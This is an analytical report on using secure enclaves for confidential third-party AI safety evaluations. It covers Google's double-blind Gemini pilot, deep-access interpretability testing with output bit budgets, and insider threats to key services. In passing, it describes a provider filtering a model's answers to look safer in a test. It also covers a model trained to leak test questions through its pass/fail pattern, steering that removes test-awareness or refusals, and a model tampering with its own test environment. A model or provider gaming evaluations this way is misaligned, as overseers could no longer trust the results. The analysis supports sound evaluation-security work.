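In August 2026 Google announced a second pilot, this time with a commercial model and unpublished questions. Its technical report, *Double Blind Evals*, gives as the main motive benchmark contamination, where test questions end up in a model's training data. It cites Xu and colleagues (2024), who found strong evidence of leaked benchmark data in about half of the 31 models they tested. It also cites Schaeffer and colleagues (2026), who found that contamination inflates scores, and does so more when more material has leaked or the model is larger. In a safety test, a contaminated model could learn to refuse the exact requests in the test and still answer similar ones.

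The report's example of deliberate manipulation is a frontier laboratory that tested 27 private variants of a model on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on users' votes, and then published the top scorer. Hiding the questions would not have stopped this selective disclosure, because a provider needs only the scores to pick the best of many attempts.

Double-blind testing would replace an arrangement in which the provider promises by contract not to log the evaluator's prompts. Google's announcement, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026), says such promises have long kept outside prompts confidential. *Double Blind Evals* agrees, but argues that prompts could still enter a later training run by accident. It cites no case where this happened, so the argument is precautionary. The precaution is reasonable, since an outsider would struggle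 to detect a leak and nobody could reverse it.

The main pilot used AILuminate, a benchmark run by the industry consortium MLCommons that tests whether chatbots give harmful answers. MLCommons' *What is the AILuminate benchmark?* lists 12,000 public practice prompts and 12,000 private ones for each language. MLCommons also keeps sets in reserve so that it can rotate prompts, but MLCommons (2026) still expects AILuminate to degrade over time. The pilot's prompts came from this reserve, and no model had processed them before.

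### Two customers in one enclave

An enclave gives a customer two protections against the cloud company, which *Double Blind Evals* calls privacy and veracity. Privacy comes from memory encryption, and veracity comes from attestation.

An enclave does not protect the customer from another party whose code runs inside it. Suppose a provider loads a model with its inference code (the program that runs the model), and an evaluator loads a set of prompts. The inference code has to read each prompt unencrypted to answer it. If the code also sends each prompt to the provider's own server, the questions leak, even though the attestation correctly confirms that this is the program running. The evaluator's scoring code could leak the model's weights in the same way.

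If both parties can read all the code, they can keep their data secret from each other by approving the code in advance. *Double Blind Evals* gives the example of the Millionaires' Problem, in which two people want to learn which of them is richer without revealing their bank balances. One of them starts an enclave running an open-source program that accepts two balances, reports whose is larger, deletes everything and shuts down. Both check the program's hash before they send their balances.

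An AI evaluation is harder because the code may be secret as well. The provider's inference code can reveal how the model works, and the evaluator's scoring code can reveal what the test measures. If both sides refuse to show their code, neither can approve the other's.

The proposed solution relies on the structure of large programs, which call smaller functions that in turn call smaller ones. At some level, the functions are too elementary to contain a trade secret. For example, PyTorch, a public machine learning library, has a function that adds arrays of numbers, whose behavior is publicly known. The code's owner can therefore show most of the code and redact the rest. A tool called syft-restrict checks that the redacted part calls only functions on an agreed allow-list, none of which can send data out of the enclave or write it anywhere from which it would leave. The other party sees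 the redacted code, with an attestation that the check took place, and decides whether to approve it.

To see why this could work, let L be the allow-list, and suppose that every function in L passes its result back to the code that called it and puts data nowhere else. A hidden program h that only chains such functions together,

h = fₙ ∘ … ∘ f₂ ∘ f₁, with every fᵢ in L,

can then release data only through its final return value. The reviewer can check L and follow where the visible code sends that value, without ever reading h. The argument fails if the checker misses a call that the program constructs while running, or if a listed function has an undocumented side effect.

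The method is better suited to the provider's code than to the evaluator's, because the evaluator's program is meant to return information to the evaluator. *Double Blind Evals* says that the evaluator's allow-list should exclude functions that leak intellectual property, but it does not explain how to recognise them. Whether a function leaks depends on the data it receives. Even a function that copies a number is a leak if the number is a model weight, so the parties also have to restrict which data the evaluator's code can access.

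An allow-list also does not prevent a provider from misrepresenting its model. The provider could build a filter out of ordinary arithmetic that recognises dangerous prompts and replaces the model's answers with refusals. The filter would call no forbidden function and send nothing out, but the evaluator would be testing a more cautious system than the one customers use. *Double Blind Evals* presents the method as a source of confidence in both privacy and veracity, but the argument about network calls supports only the claim about privacy.

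With PySyft, the party that launches the enclave can switch it off but has no other special power. Each party checks the attestation, uploads its assets and code, and reviews what the other has submitted. They can exchange mock versions first if their programs need to fit together closely. The code runs only after both approve it, and they decide beforehand whether one or both will receive the result.

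### Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite in the enclave

The 2026 pilot tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a proprietary model from Google DeepMind. The first evaluator was the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI). Brundage's *The Launch of AVERI* describes it as a US non-profit think tank working to make third-party auditing of frontier AI effective and universal. The Singapore AI Safety Institute (Singapore AISI) then tested the model with its own private prompts, designed to elicit content that would be harmful in Singapore's context.

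The enclave ran in Google Cloud's Confidential Space, on a machine with an Intel processor with TDX and one H100 GPU in confidential mode. Google streamed the uncompressed weights into the enclave at start-up. Google's serving software ran the model and exchanged messages with the other programs through Unix domain sockets, which connect programs on the same machine without using a network. This layout helps protect the weights, because an evaluator's program that exchanges only prompts and answers with the serving software does not need to handle them.

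AVERI's prompts covered chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive hazards, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime. AVERI encrypted the prompts before the run and decrypted the outputs afterwards, and its staff judged the model's answers. AVERI was allowed to see the answers themselves, as it would have through an ordinary API, whereas the evaluator in the report's general scheme receives only aggregate metrics. According to OpenMined, Google DeepMind could see neither the prompts nor the answers.

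This keeps the provider from learning about the test through its results, but it also prevents Google from checking AVERI's judgments. If the two disagreed about whether the model had failed a prompt, AVERI would have to reveal the prompt to settle the dispute, and MLCommons would lose it from the reserve.

### The design and what the partners deployed

*Double Blind Evals* describes a stricter system than the one that ran, and its discussion section lists the differences.

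| Part of the system | Design | 2026 pilot | What AVERI had to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider's inference code | Visible, or redacted and limited to allow-listed functions | Some of Google's proprietary code escaped both inspection and the allow-list | Google, not to have the code copy prompts or alter answers |
| Operating system | Anyone can rebuild it from public source and get the same hash | Public source and published hashes, but outsiders cannot reproduce the builds | Google's build process and whoever validated it |
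| Check of the attestation | Each party does its own and needs no central service | Google's services signed and verified the report | Google's verdict |
| Closed chip firmware | Trust in the chip maker | The same | Intel and NVIDIA |

The first gap weakens the design's central idea. To restrict hidden code to public functions, Google would have had to rewrite its inference software using only components from open-source libraries. The partners decided this was too much engineering for the project. The report does not say how much code remained unchecked or what that code did.

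Google's software for running the model had to handle every prompt in readable form, so any unchecked part of it could have exposed the prompts. The surrounding software could still have protected them by blocking Google's software from using the network. The use of local sockets is compatible with such a block, but the report does not say whether one was in place.

The operating system is open source, and Google publishes the hashes that an attestation should contain. An outside party has validated the build pipeline. But each build takes a private signing key as an input, so an evaluator who compiles the same source code gets a different result and cannot confirm that the published hash was produced from that source.

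The third gap is that AVERI relied on a statement from Google that the enclave was genuine and ran the expected software, rather than solely on its own check of the chip maker's signature. If that statement were false, AVERI could encrypt its prompts for a machine that Google could read.

### When one company fills several roles

*Double Blind Evals* makes one main security claim, that a cloud company and a hardware manufacturer would have to collude to break an enclave's guarantees. The cloud company controls the machine but lacks the secrets inside the chip, and the manufacturer could misuse those secrets but does not have the machine. A user can therefore trust the enclave if they think the two companies have too little to gain from colluding. The claim assumes that the software is sound and that the cloud company cannot defeat the chip through physical access alone.

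Let H stand for a dishonest host and C for a dishonest chip maker. Under the design,

breach = H ∧ C,

so both have to misbehave. The pilot added three other ways to reach the prompts: unchecked inference code that leaks them (U), a doctored operating system (O) and a false verdict from the attestation service (S). The condition becomes

breach = U ∨ O ∨ S ∨ (H ∧ C).

Google wrote the unchecked code, built the operating system and ran the attestation service, so it could have obtained the prompts without help from Intel or NVIDIA. If a network block had confined the inference code, Google would also have needed to tamper with its own operating system. There is no evidence that Google tried to obtain the prompts.

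The 2024 trial had separated these roles much better, even though it had nothing valuable to protect.

| Role | 2024 trial | 2026 pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Provider | Anthropic, with GPT-2 as a stand-in | Google DeepMind |
| Evaluator | UK AISI | AVERI; Singapore AISI |
| Source of the questions | Five rows of a biology dataset | MLCommons; Singapore AISI |
| Host | Microsoft | Google |
| Chip makers | AMD and NVIDIA | Intel and NVIDIA |
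| Verification of the attestation | Microsoft and NVIDIA | Google |

OpenMined, which supplied PySyft in both pilots, is less separate from Google than the table might suggest. *Double Blind Evals* lists both as affiliations of its first author, Andrew Trask, and OpenMined names Google among its early funders. PySyft is open source, so an evaluator can inspect its code instead of relying on OpenMined's independence.

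Because Google supplied both the model and the cloud, the pilot did not test whether it would trust an enclave on another company's machines to protect its weights. A provider would have to accept that risk for the roles to separate as they did in 2024. An ordinary API test would also have kept the weights on Google's cloud and hidden them from AVERI. The enclave's main new benefit was secrecy for the prompts, which depended on Google's good conduct.

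Even so, the enclave gave AVERI protection against accidents. With an API, a misconfigured log on the provider's servers could copy the prompts into a store of training data. In the enclave, a leak through one of the three gaps would most likely have required someone to tamper with a specific program or service, or a bug in the code that nobody outside Google had checked. The enclave also protected the prompts from cloud administrators who could read memory on ordinary machines. This is a substantial improvement against inadvertent contamination, which is the concern in much of the report, but it does much less against a provider that has decided to cheat.

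*Double Blind Evals* states that AVERI knew about the unchecked code and accepted the overall set-up, but does not give AVERI's reasons. The set-up was at least safer for AVERI's prompts than an API, and AVERI's mission depends on auditors getting secure access to unpublished company information. The report does not say whether Singapore AISI received the same explanation before its test, though one of the institute's staff is a co-author.

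### What the partners published

The technical report describes the hardware, the software components, the types of prompt and the gaps in the deployment. It omits the scores from both evaluations and the number of prompts the evaluators used. Google's and OpenMined's announcements give no results either. A relying party can learn that the evaluations took place, but not how safely Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite responded.

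The report also includes no attestation report and no hash of the weights or the test, which an outsider would need to check the run. Without a hash of the weights, nobody can later show that the model in the enclave was the one Google serves to customers, and an outsider cannot compute a hash of weights that Google keeps secret. AVERI could make a rougher check by sending AILuminate's public practice prompts to both the enclave and Google's commercial API and comparing the answers, though the report mentions no such comparison. A large difference would be suspicious, but a small one would not rule out special treatment of the private prompts.

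The report's claim that the system adds less than 5% to computing time also comes from elsewhere, a 2023 NVIDIA article about the H100. The report gives no timings from the pilot, so it is hard to assess the statement that computing overhead is no longer the main obstacle. The 2024 timings support that statement for a tiny test, in which people took far longer to agree than the computation took to run. For the 2026 pilot, the partners say the obstacles were legal agreements and code review, but they do not say how long either took.

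Google's announcement makes stronger claims than the technical report. Isaac and colleagues write that the parties can "cryptographically verify" that the model and the test data remain private, and that Google cannot see the evaluator's prompts. They do not mention the unchecked code, the builds that outsiders cannot reproduce or Google's role in verification. Given those gaps, the evidence supports only the narrower claim that Google could not see the prompts as long as its own software and services behaved as described.

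The partners want to automate the checks to reduce the human work. They compare their goal to the lock icon that web browsers used to mark a secure connection, an idea participants had already raised in the 2024 trial. Such a symbol would save time, but in this pilot the important facts were who had built and verified each part. A lock would have looked the same whether Google or an independent organisation had checked the attestation, so an evaluation system would also need to show who did the checking.

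They also plan to extend the method to clusters of GPUs, since a single H100 cannot hold the largest models, and they speculate that attestation could stop a model that tampers with its own test environment. Closing the three gaps in the existing design may matter more to evaluators. The operating-system problem looks the easiest to fix, because a builder can often add signatures after compiling the software and let outsiders compare the unsigned parts. An evaluator or a third party could run the attestation check. Replacing the proprietary inference code would be a greater burden on the provider, which has the least reason to do it because the evaluator is the main beneficiary.

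Government evaluators may be better placed to insist on such changes. In March 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) announced that its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had signed a research agreement with OpenMined. *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026) says the two will study evaluations in which the model, the data or the benchmark must stay confidential, and that the results will inform voluntary standards. The announcement lists PySyft as part of the software they will use, but sets no requirements for who may host or verify the enclave.

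The centre, now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, also has its own sensitive questions to protect. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions that the centre developed with Scale AI. The questions concern knowledge with both peaceful and dangerous uses, and Scale says models must not be exposed to them in advance.

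NIST is also trying a more traditional arrangement. MeriTalk's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program* reports that, under a programme launched in July 2026, data owners submit tests and providers submit models to an environment that NIST runs. NIST promises that nobody will train a model on the test data. Both sides have to trust NIST, but it is neither the model's provider nor a competitor.

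## Deep access for evaluators: limiting what leaves the enclave

In the Gemini pilot, AVERI could send prompts and read answers, much as an API customer can. Other evaluators want to observe the model's internal computation, and that access could let them steal the model. The adversary here has permission to use the enclave, and may be an evaluator that wants a copy of the weights or a dishonest employee of an honest evaluator.

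With black-box access, an evaluator can only send inputs and read outputs. Grey-box access gives it selected internal signals but not the weights, and white-box access gives it the weights and everything the model computes from them. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) plots levels of access against security risks in an "Access–Risk Matrix". According to RUSI, the British defence institute that published the work, these risks include theft of intellectual property, manipulation of the model and its use as a weapon.

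The argument for going beyond black-box tests is that very different models can give the same answers. If a model refuses every question about pathogens, training may have removed the knowledge or only taught the model to refuse. Apollo Research (2026), which evaluates models for deceptive behaviour, warns that without deeper access, governments and outside evaluators may soon struggle to verify rigorous claims about loss of control. Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, argue that evaluators must understand a model's internals to find hidden risks and check compliance with ethical and regulatory standards.

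Regulation increasingly calls for outside scrutiny but has not settled how deep it should go. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI expects providers to give external evaluators "appropriate" access, but does not explain what that means in practice. Illinois' SB 315 requires large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year to check that they comply with the law. Even so, *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) finds that most outside evaluators have had no access to developers' live internal systems. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that academics agree deeper access improves scrutiny, and that there is a gap between the secure infrastructure that is possible and what organisations have built.

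### What internal signals reveal

A language model passes each token (a word or part of a word) through a stack of layers, and each layer produces a list of numbers called activations. An evaluator can train a probe, which is a small classifier that reads a list of activations, h, and estimates whether some property is present:

p = σ(u · h + b).

Here u and b are numbers learned from examples, and σ turns the sum into a probability. A probe might estimate whether the model recognises a question as a test, even when its answer gives no sign of this.

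The raw lists of activations also reveal the model's design. Their length is the width of the network, and the number of lists per token gives its depth. Enough of them can reveal the weights themselves. Suppose one step of the network multiplies an input x by a secret weight matrix W to give y = Wx. If an evaluator records x and y for as many linearly independent inputs as x has entries, and arranges them as the columns of matrices X and Y, then Y = WX and the evaluator can recover the weights of that step as W = YX⁻¹. Real networks also contain nonlinear steps and rounding, which make this harder. But activations still give someone training an imitation of the model much more to match than text alone.

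Steering changes the activations while the model runs. The evaluator adds a vector v, which represents some concept, with a strength α:

h′ = h + αv.

If v represents the model's recognition of tests, subtracting it can show whether the model behaves worse when it does not detect a test. Steering can also weaken refusals, which lets an evaluator check whether dangerous knowledge remains, but the evaluator may then obtain that knowledge. With steering, the evaluator can also feed any state into the middle of the network and study the remaining layers separately.

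A gradient measures how much an output would change if each number in the input changed slightly. Evaluators use input gradients to find the words that most influenced an answer, or to search for prompts that defeat a safeguard. The simplest possible model shows the risk. If its output is s = w · x, then

∂s/∂x = w,

and one gradient discloses all the weights. A gradient from a deep network describes only the model's behaviour near one input, but every further gradient tells the evaluator more. An interface can therefore reveal parameters without ever returning one directly.

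### An interface in place of the weights

*Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations*, a contribution to the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), proposes "de facto glass-box" evaluation. According to its abstract, black-box tests cannot reliably detect suppressed capabilities, covert mechanisms or poorly removed hazardous knowledge. In the proposed system, confidential computing protects the model and the test from the host. A standard Evaluation Instrumentation Interface gives the evaluator analytical signals but no raw parameters. A governed egress pipeline controls what data leaves the system, which limits how much of the model the evaluator could extract.

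The abstract also mentions a formal threat model, an analysis of the remaining risks and three ways to deploy the system, each distributing trust differently. It does not list the adversaries, describe the deployments or give a numerical bound or theorem, so "bounds extraction risk" is best read as a design aim. According to the abstract, the confidential-computing layer is ready for production, but the instrumentation layer still needs building and testing.

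To protect the weights, the design needs a threat model that includes an evaluator who chooses prompts, steering vectors and analysis code to extract as much as possible, keeps every permitted output, and returns for more runs. The design must also assume that the controlled exit is the only exit, that the interface works as specified, and that the enclave keeps the host out.

The importance of the last assumption depends on who hosts the machine. If the provider does, the weights stay on its premises and the enclave mainly protects the evaluator's questions. If the evaluator does, the provider relies on the enclave to protect the weights. A neutral host holds both sides' secrets but has less reason to steal them.

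Calling the ICML design "production-ready" is too generous if the host is hostile. ANSSI considers confidential computing a useful extra layer of defence, but concludes that it is not secure enough against an administrator who carries out targeted, active attacks. It also notes that the technology lacks security certifications. The design may still be ready for an evaluation in which both parties trust the host not to attack the machine, but that is a weaker threat model than one in which the host is untrusted.

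The assumption of a single exit conflicts with the way researchers study models. They look at one result, form an idea and write new code to test it. *INTCC* (2026) describes the fixed security model of enclaves as poorly suited to such interactive work. Its example is Confidential Containers, an open-source project for running packaged software in enclaves. The project's production settings disable the command for opening a session inside a running program. A person typing commands after attestation could change what the software does. *INTCC* proposes a framework that would check such sessions as they run without exposing the analyst's code.

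A fixed menu of operations avoids the open session but limits what an evaluator can investigate. *vLLM-lens*, an open-source tool for reading and changing activations, supports probes and steering across several GPUs, but adding a new kind of hook (a piece of code attached to a layer) requires editing its source. In an enclave, that edit would change the measurement, and the provider would have to approve the new version. A fixed menu would probably give evaluators most of what they need for repeated tests, but in open-ended research each new idea could require another round of negotiation.

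The menu also must not reveal the model's architecture. *Double Blind Evals* includes in its next milestone software that lets an evaluator write instructions to be run later while hiding the model's internal structure. Such an interface could let the evaluator ask for "a layer halfway through" instead of layer 39 of 78, and return a probe's result instead of the activations. Either the provider would then have to report truthfully which layer it used, or the attested code would have to check.

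### Counting the bits

To put a number on what leaves the enclave, suppose that each run can end in one of N possible outputs. Let W be the secret weights and Y the output. The information that Y carries about W, in bits, satisfies

I(W; Y) ≤ H(Y) ≤ log₂ N,

where H(Y) is an outsider's uncertainty about the output before the run. The bound holds whatever code the evaluator runs inside, because it depends only on how many different outputs can emerge. In terms of guessing, if a thief's best guess at a secret is right with probability p before the run, it is right with probability at most Np afterwards, on average over the outputs. A secret with a million equally likely values could shrink to one with about 2,000 when N is 501.

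An evaluator might run a 500-question test on a model with 744 billion parameters, roughly the size of GLM-5.1, an open-weight model used in the trial described below. At 8 bits per parameter, the weights occupy 5.95 trillion bits, or 744 gigabytes.

| Permitted output of one run | Calculation | Most it can carry | Runs needed to match the size of the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score from 0 to 500 | log₂ 501 | 9 bits | 660 billion |
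| Pass or fail for each question | 500 × log₂ 2 | 500 bits | 12 billion |
| 500 answers of 300 tokens | 150,000 × log₂ 128,000 | 2.5 million bits | 2.3 million |
| One layer's activations for those answers | 150,000 × 88,000 | 13 billion bits | 450 |

The third row assumes a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, so each token carries at most about 17 bits. The fourth row's figure comes from Goodfire's *Interpretability infra at frontier scale*, which reports that activations from one layer of another large model, Kimi K2 Thinking, took up about 33 terabytes for 3 billion tokens after compression. That is about 11 kilobytes, or 88,000 bits, per token. GLM-5.1's activations may take up more or less space, but exporting them would clearly release far more data per token than exporting text.

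The table also shows how much analysis inside the enclave can reduce the output. If a probe runs there and only its yes-or-no verdict on each answer leaves, the output falls from 13 billion bits to 500. However, the evaluator cannot explore the raw data later, which may matter if the probe turns out to be poor.

Many recent models contain groups of specialised subnetworks, called experts, and use only a few for each token. Records of which experts a model used are smaller than activations, but still large. According to Vultr's *GLM 5.1*, the model of that name picks 8 out of 256. There are about 410 trillion possible combinations, so the record for one token in one layer carries up to 49 bits, almost three times as much as the token itself.

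Over several runs the numbers of possible outputs multiply, so the bits add up:

total ≤ log₂ N₁ + log₂ N₂ + … + log₂ Nₖ.

A thousand scores carry at most about 9,000 bits, roughly a page of plain text, while a thousand sets of full answers can carry 2.5 billion bits, or 318 megabytes. An evaluator who received full answers from one run a minute would need about four and a half years to receive as many bits as the weights contain, or about 16 days with a hundred enclaves in parallel.

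The provider therefore has to set a budget across runs. A fresh enclave keeps no record of earlier runs, and a counter stored on the host's disk is only as reliable as the host. The provider can instead count the runs itself, since each one requires it to release its decryption key, and refuse the key once the budget is used up. However, a provider could use the same power to end a test that is going badly. If two evaluators may pool their results, the provider has to add their budgets together.

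### The exit has to enforce the format

The 9-bit limit holds only if the output is checked. If the enclave returns the score as a 64-bit number, up to 64 bits can leave, even if a valid score has only 501 possible values. Secret scoring code could then hide pieces of the weights in the unused bits, a risk that the Cambridge design left to a regulator's review. The exit itself should reject anything except a whole number from 0 to 500.

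Error messages and finishing times can also carry information out of the enclave. Allowing "the run failed" as a single extra result raises N from 501 to 502, which hardly matters, but a free-text error log could carry thousands of bits. An evaluator whose code can finish at any chosen second within an hour can send log₂ 3,600, or about 12 bits, through the finishing time alone, which is more than the score can carry. Releasing every result at a fixed time would remove the timing channel, provided the evaluator cannot observe the machine in other ways.

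For full answers, the exit can also check that the text came from the model. Otherwise the evaluator's code could ignore the model's answers and use all 2.5 million bits to send out the model's weights disguised as text. If only genuine answers can leave, the evaluator learns only what those answers reveal, which is usually much less than the upper bound, though the amount is hard to calculate.

A provider's employee could inspect the outputs instead, but the answers would reveal the evaluator's questions. *Auditor in a box* proposes running an open-source language model inside an enclave, where it can check material within an agreed scope, for example in repeated external audits of a developer's internal practices. For deep-access tests, such a model could read transcripts or records of activations and release a short verdict from a fixed list, which would keep N small and so limit what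 leaks from the enclave. However, the verdict could still be wrong, because a provider could practise against the same public model in advance, and text the model reads might manipulate it.

### Why a small leak can matter

An output far smaller than the weights can still leak a secret, because a thief may not want the whole file. A model's depth, for example, is usually below 256 layers, so it fits in 8 bits. An evaluator with secret scoring code could read the number of layers and report it as the score. A single 9-bit result could carry that number and still pass the format check at the exit. McCann-Sayles and Verma (2026) note in *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* that even the size of the weights or of the serving code can be highly sensitive. The bit budget should therefore be paired with a second rule that keeps the evaluator's code from reading data it doesn't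 need.

Dangerous content is also compact. A 300-token answer carries at most about 5,100 bits, or 640 bytes, which may be enough for the missing step in a recipe for a weapon. If the evaluator has used steering to switch off refusals, the harm comes from the answer itself, not the weights. For such questions, releasing a grade assigned inside the enclave is safer than releasing the text, but the evaluator must then trust whoever or whatever did the grading.

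A competitor may also settle for an imitation, training its own model on another model's answers without learning any of the original weights. This method is called distillation. The imitation can be much smaller than the original. A model with 8 billion parameters at 4 bits each occupies 32 billion bits, less than 1% of the 5.95 trillion in the example. Not all of those bits have to come from the original model, since public text supplies most of what the imitation needs. The table therefore doesn't show how many runs a competitor would need to build a useful product. If a provider built its model on a public one, the secret part is smaller still.

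The same arithmetic applies in the other direction, with the test questions as the secret and the provider as the adversary. The provider learns little from an ordinary score, but it can prepare its model to answer correctly or wrongly in a pattern that encodes the questions. A question of 100 tokens from the same vocabulary contains at most about 1,700 bits. If the provider receives 500 pass-or-fail results per run, which carry at most 500 bits, it could recover one question in four runs by having the model send a different piece each time. At 500 bits per run, all 500 questions would take about 1,700 runs, and fewer in practice, because English is far more predictable than random tokens.

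With only the total score, each run carries 9 bits, and the same question takes up to 190 runs. It is safest to give the provider no result. If the provider insists on one, the evaluator can send a single number and refuse to test near-identical models repeatedly on the same questions.

### The GLM-5.1 trial

The Brussels policy organisation Pour Demain, where Farrell works, has tried grey-box evaluation on a large model. McCann-Sayles and Verma describe this work for Tinfoil, which sells the enclave platform used in the trial and so has a commercial interest in the account. Pour Demain ran GLM-5.1 on eight NVIDIA H200 GPUs in confidential mode, with *vLLM-lens* attached. Its proposed system lets an evaluator capture activations, steer the model, analyse which experts it uses and compute input gradients, while access and exit controls restrict and monitor the data that leaves. The system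 closely resembles the instrumentation and egress layers of the ICML design.

McCann-Sayles and Verma's main result is that confidential mode adds 33% to 38% overhead. They attribute the whole range to GLM-5.1, but their table lists 33.4% for that model, and the 38.3% comes from a set of timings whose model they do not name.

| Software | Confidential mode off | Confidential mode on | Increase | Increase for GLM-5.1 |
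|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary vLLM, with CUDA Graphs | 0.445 s | 0.494 s | 11.1% | 6.7% |
| Ordinary vLLM, without CUDA Graphs | 1.589 s | 2.114 s | 33.1% | not given |
| *vLLM-lens*, without CUDA Graphs | 1.567 s | 2.168 s | 38.3% | 33.4% |

The cause is the traffic between the machine's main processor and its GPUs. The processor normally sends the GPU hundreds of separate instructions to produce one token. vLLM, a widely used program for serving language models, avoids most of this with CUDA Graphs, a feature that records the sequence once and replays it with a single instruction. The replay runs entirely on the GPU, so it never reaches the Python code that *vLLM-lens* uses to copy out activations. *vLLM-lens* therefore turns CUDA Graphs off, and the processor must again send each instruction separately.

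Confidential mode encrypts this traffic but lets the GPU compute at nearly full speed, so the time it adds grows with the number of crossings. In the timings above, it added 0.049 seconds with recordings and 0.525 seconds without them, more than ten times as much. Attaching *vLLM-lens* raised the added time only slightly further, to 0.601 seconds, so the hooks themselves account for little of it.

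The headline percentages leave out the comparison with normal service, which an evaluator also needs. Reading activations in confidential mode was 4.9 times slower than ordinary vLLM (2.168 seconds versus 0.445). Most of this slowdown would remain on an unprotected machine, because turning off the recordings alone made vLLM 3.6 times slower. The delay is tolerable for a test of 500 questions, but it would matter more for the kind of research that Goodfire describes, which needs billions of tokens at tens of thousands of tokens per second.

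McCann-Sayles and Verma suggest keeping the recordings for every layer without a hook, which would recover some of the speed, but they leave this to future work. Other measurements suggest that the slowdown can be reduced, but also that the usual figure of 5% to 7% does not always apply. *EnclaveX* (2026) found that confidential mode cut tokens per second by 35% to 63% in ordinary inference without hooks. The loss was smallest with large batches, where the GPU computes for longer between crossings. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) reports that changes to software and settings remove most of the slowdown on NVIDIA's newer chips.

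The trial is good evidence that existing interpretability tools can run on a very large model inside an enclave, but weaker evidence that the enclave can protect the model, because the weights were public. Vultr lists GLM-5.1 under the MIT licence, which allows anyone to use and copy it, so no provider had to decide whether to risk a trade secret. Tinfoil reports the system's speed and says that Pour Demain demonstrated its access controls, but gives no bit budget and describes no attempt to get around the limits on what leaves the enclave. Testers could measure the protection directly with the same public model by hiding a random number among the weights, letting a hostile evaluator use every permitted operation, and comparing the number of bits recovered with the budget.

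## Insiders: a confidential inference design and an audit of a deployed system

An evaluation can go wrong because one of the organisations cheats, or because one person inside an honest organisation does. If a provider's managers want the test questions, they can order engineers to change the software, approve the change and delete the logs, so the evaluator needs evidence that the provider cannot fake. A dishonest engineer at an honest provider can do only what one job allows, and the employer wants to stop the theft. It can split sensitive tasks between colleagues, keep logs that the engineer cannot edit, and dismiss or sue anyone it catches.

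In the Gemini pilot, AVERI had to trust both Google as a company and any Google engineer who could change the unchecked inference code. An outsider with an employee's stolen password poses the same threat as an insider, because they have the same access.

### Five insiders and what an enclave does about them

| Insider | What this person could do | Effect of using an enclave |
|---|---|---|
| System operator at the host | Read memory, copy the weights and questions, alter the run | Leaves the trusted set as long as the isolation holds and the software checks its inputs, but can still stop the test |
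| Build engineer | Add hidden code while compiling or packaging the software | Stays in the trusted set unless others can rebuild the software and compare |
| Key custodian | Decrypt the weights or questions, or approve someone else's request | Stays in the trusted set unless the key never leaves an enclave |
| Evaluator's analyst | Leak questions and results, or use test code to extract the model | Stays trusted with questions and results; output limits restrict what the analyst learns about the weights |
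| Employee of the hardware vendor | Forge attestation reports or plant a flaw in the firmware | Stays in the trusted set, and more depends on this person than before |

The enclave alone protects against only the operator, who may still regain some power through physical access to the machine. This is still a large gain, because the operator often works for a cloud company that neither the provider nor the evaluator controls. Protecting against the other four requires further measures.

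### Releasing the weights only to approved code

Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) gives design principles for running a model inside an enclave. Anthropic develops the Claude models, and Pattern Labs is a security company now called Irregular. The paper describes no working system and reports no measurements. Its design involves a provider, a host and a user who sends prompts. In a test, the evaluator would act as the user.

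Pattern Labs and Anthropic assume that the attacker controls every machine and network outside the enclave. The attacker may have hacked in or recruited an insider, or may be one of the other parties. A dishonest host and a dishonest employee of the host are therefore the same adversary in this threat model, and the enclave has to stop both.

The design has three components:

- The inference service is the enclave itself, along with ordinary programs on the host that launch it and carry its traffic through a single channel.
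- Model provisioning is the procedure by which the provider encrypts the weights before storing them with the host.
- The development and build environment is where engineers write and package the enclave's software.

The enclave's software is a general loader that can run many different models. It contains no secrets, so every party can read its source code, and it should seldom need to change. Google's unchecked inference code did not follow this principle.

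The weights reach the enclave in encrypted form, and a separate key service decides whether to unlock them. Let W be the weights. The provider encrypts W with a data key, d, and then encrypts d with a master key, k, that stays inside the key service:

C = Enc(d, W) and c = Enc(k, d).

The host can store both C and c, since neither is any use without k. When the enclave starts, it sends the key service c and an attestation report containing its measurement, m, and a one-time public key, pk. If the report is valid and m is on a list, A, of approved measurements, the service recovers d and replies with

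r = Enc(pk, d).

Only the enclave holds the matching private key, so only it can recover d and decrypt W. An operator who copies everything that passes through the host cannot read any of it.

### Who can change the list

With this arrangement, nobody needs to know the key, but anyone who can edit A can add their own program's measurement and receive d. Pattern Labs and Anthropic give the example of an attacker who takes over the provider's administrator account at AWS. The attacker finds the encrypted weights in cloud storage, changes the policy on the key and decrypts the weights without attacking the enclave.

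The people who can do this depend on where the key service runs.

| Location of the key service | Who could still misuse it | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The host's cloud | The provider's cloud administrators and the host's staff | Little extra work, because some clouds support enclaves directly |
| A machine that the provider controls | The provider's own key administrators | The provider has to build a secure service and check attestation reports correctly |
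| Inside the enclave | Anyone who can put bad code into the enclave | Some enclaves have no permanent storage, so the key service has to stay running |

According to the paper, moving the service to the provider's own machine eliminates the risk of hostile policy edits. The move does stop an attacker who has only the cloud account, but a dishonest administrator of the new service could still change the list.

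Requiring two people to approve each change reduces this risk, and so does giving fewer people the right to make changes. Suppose that 20 people can edit the list, and that each has an independent 1% chance of being dishonest or losing control of their account. If any one of them can act alone, the chance that at least one is a threat is

1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 18%.

If every change needs two approvals, at least two of the 20 have to be compromised:

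1 − 0.99²⁰ − 20 × 0.01 × 0.99¹⁹ ≈ 1.7%.

With only five people and two approvals, the figure falls to about 0.1%. The 1% is only an illustration, and an intelligence service that recruits one administrator may well recruit another. The rule also does not protect against a cheating organisation, because its managers can instruct both approvers.

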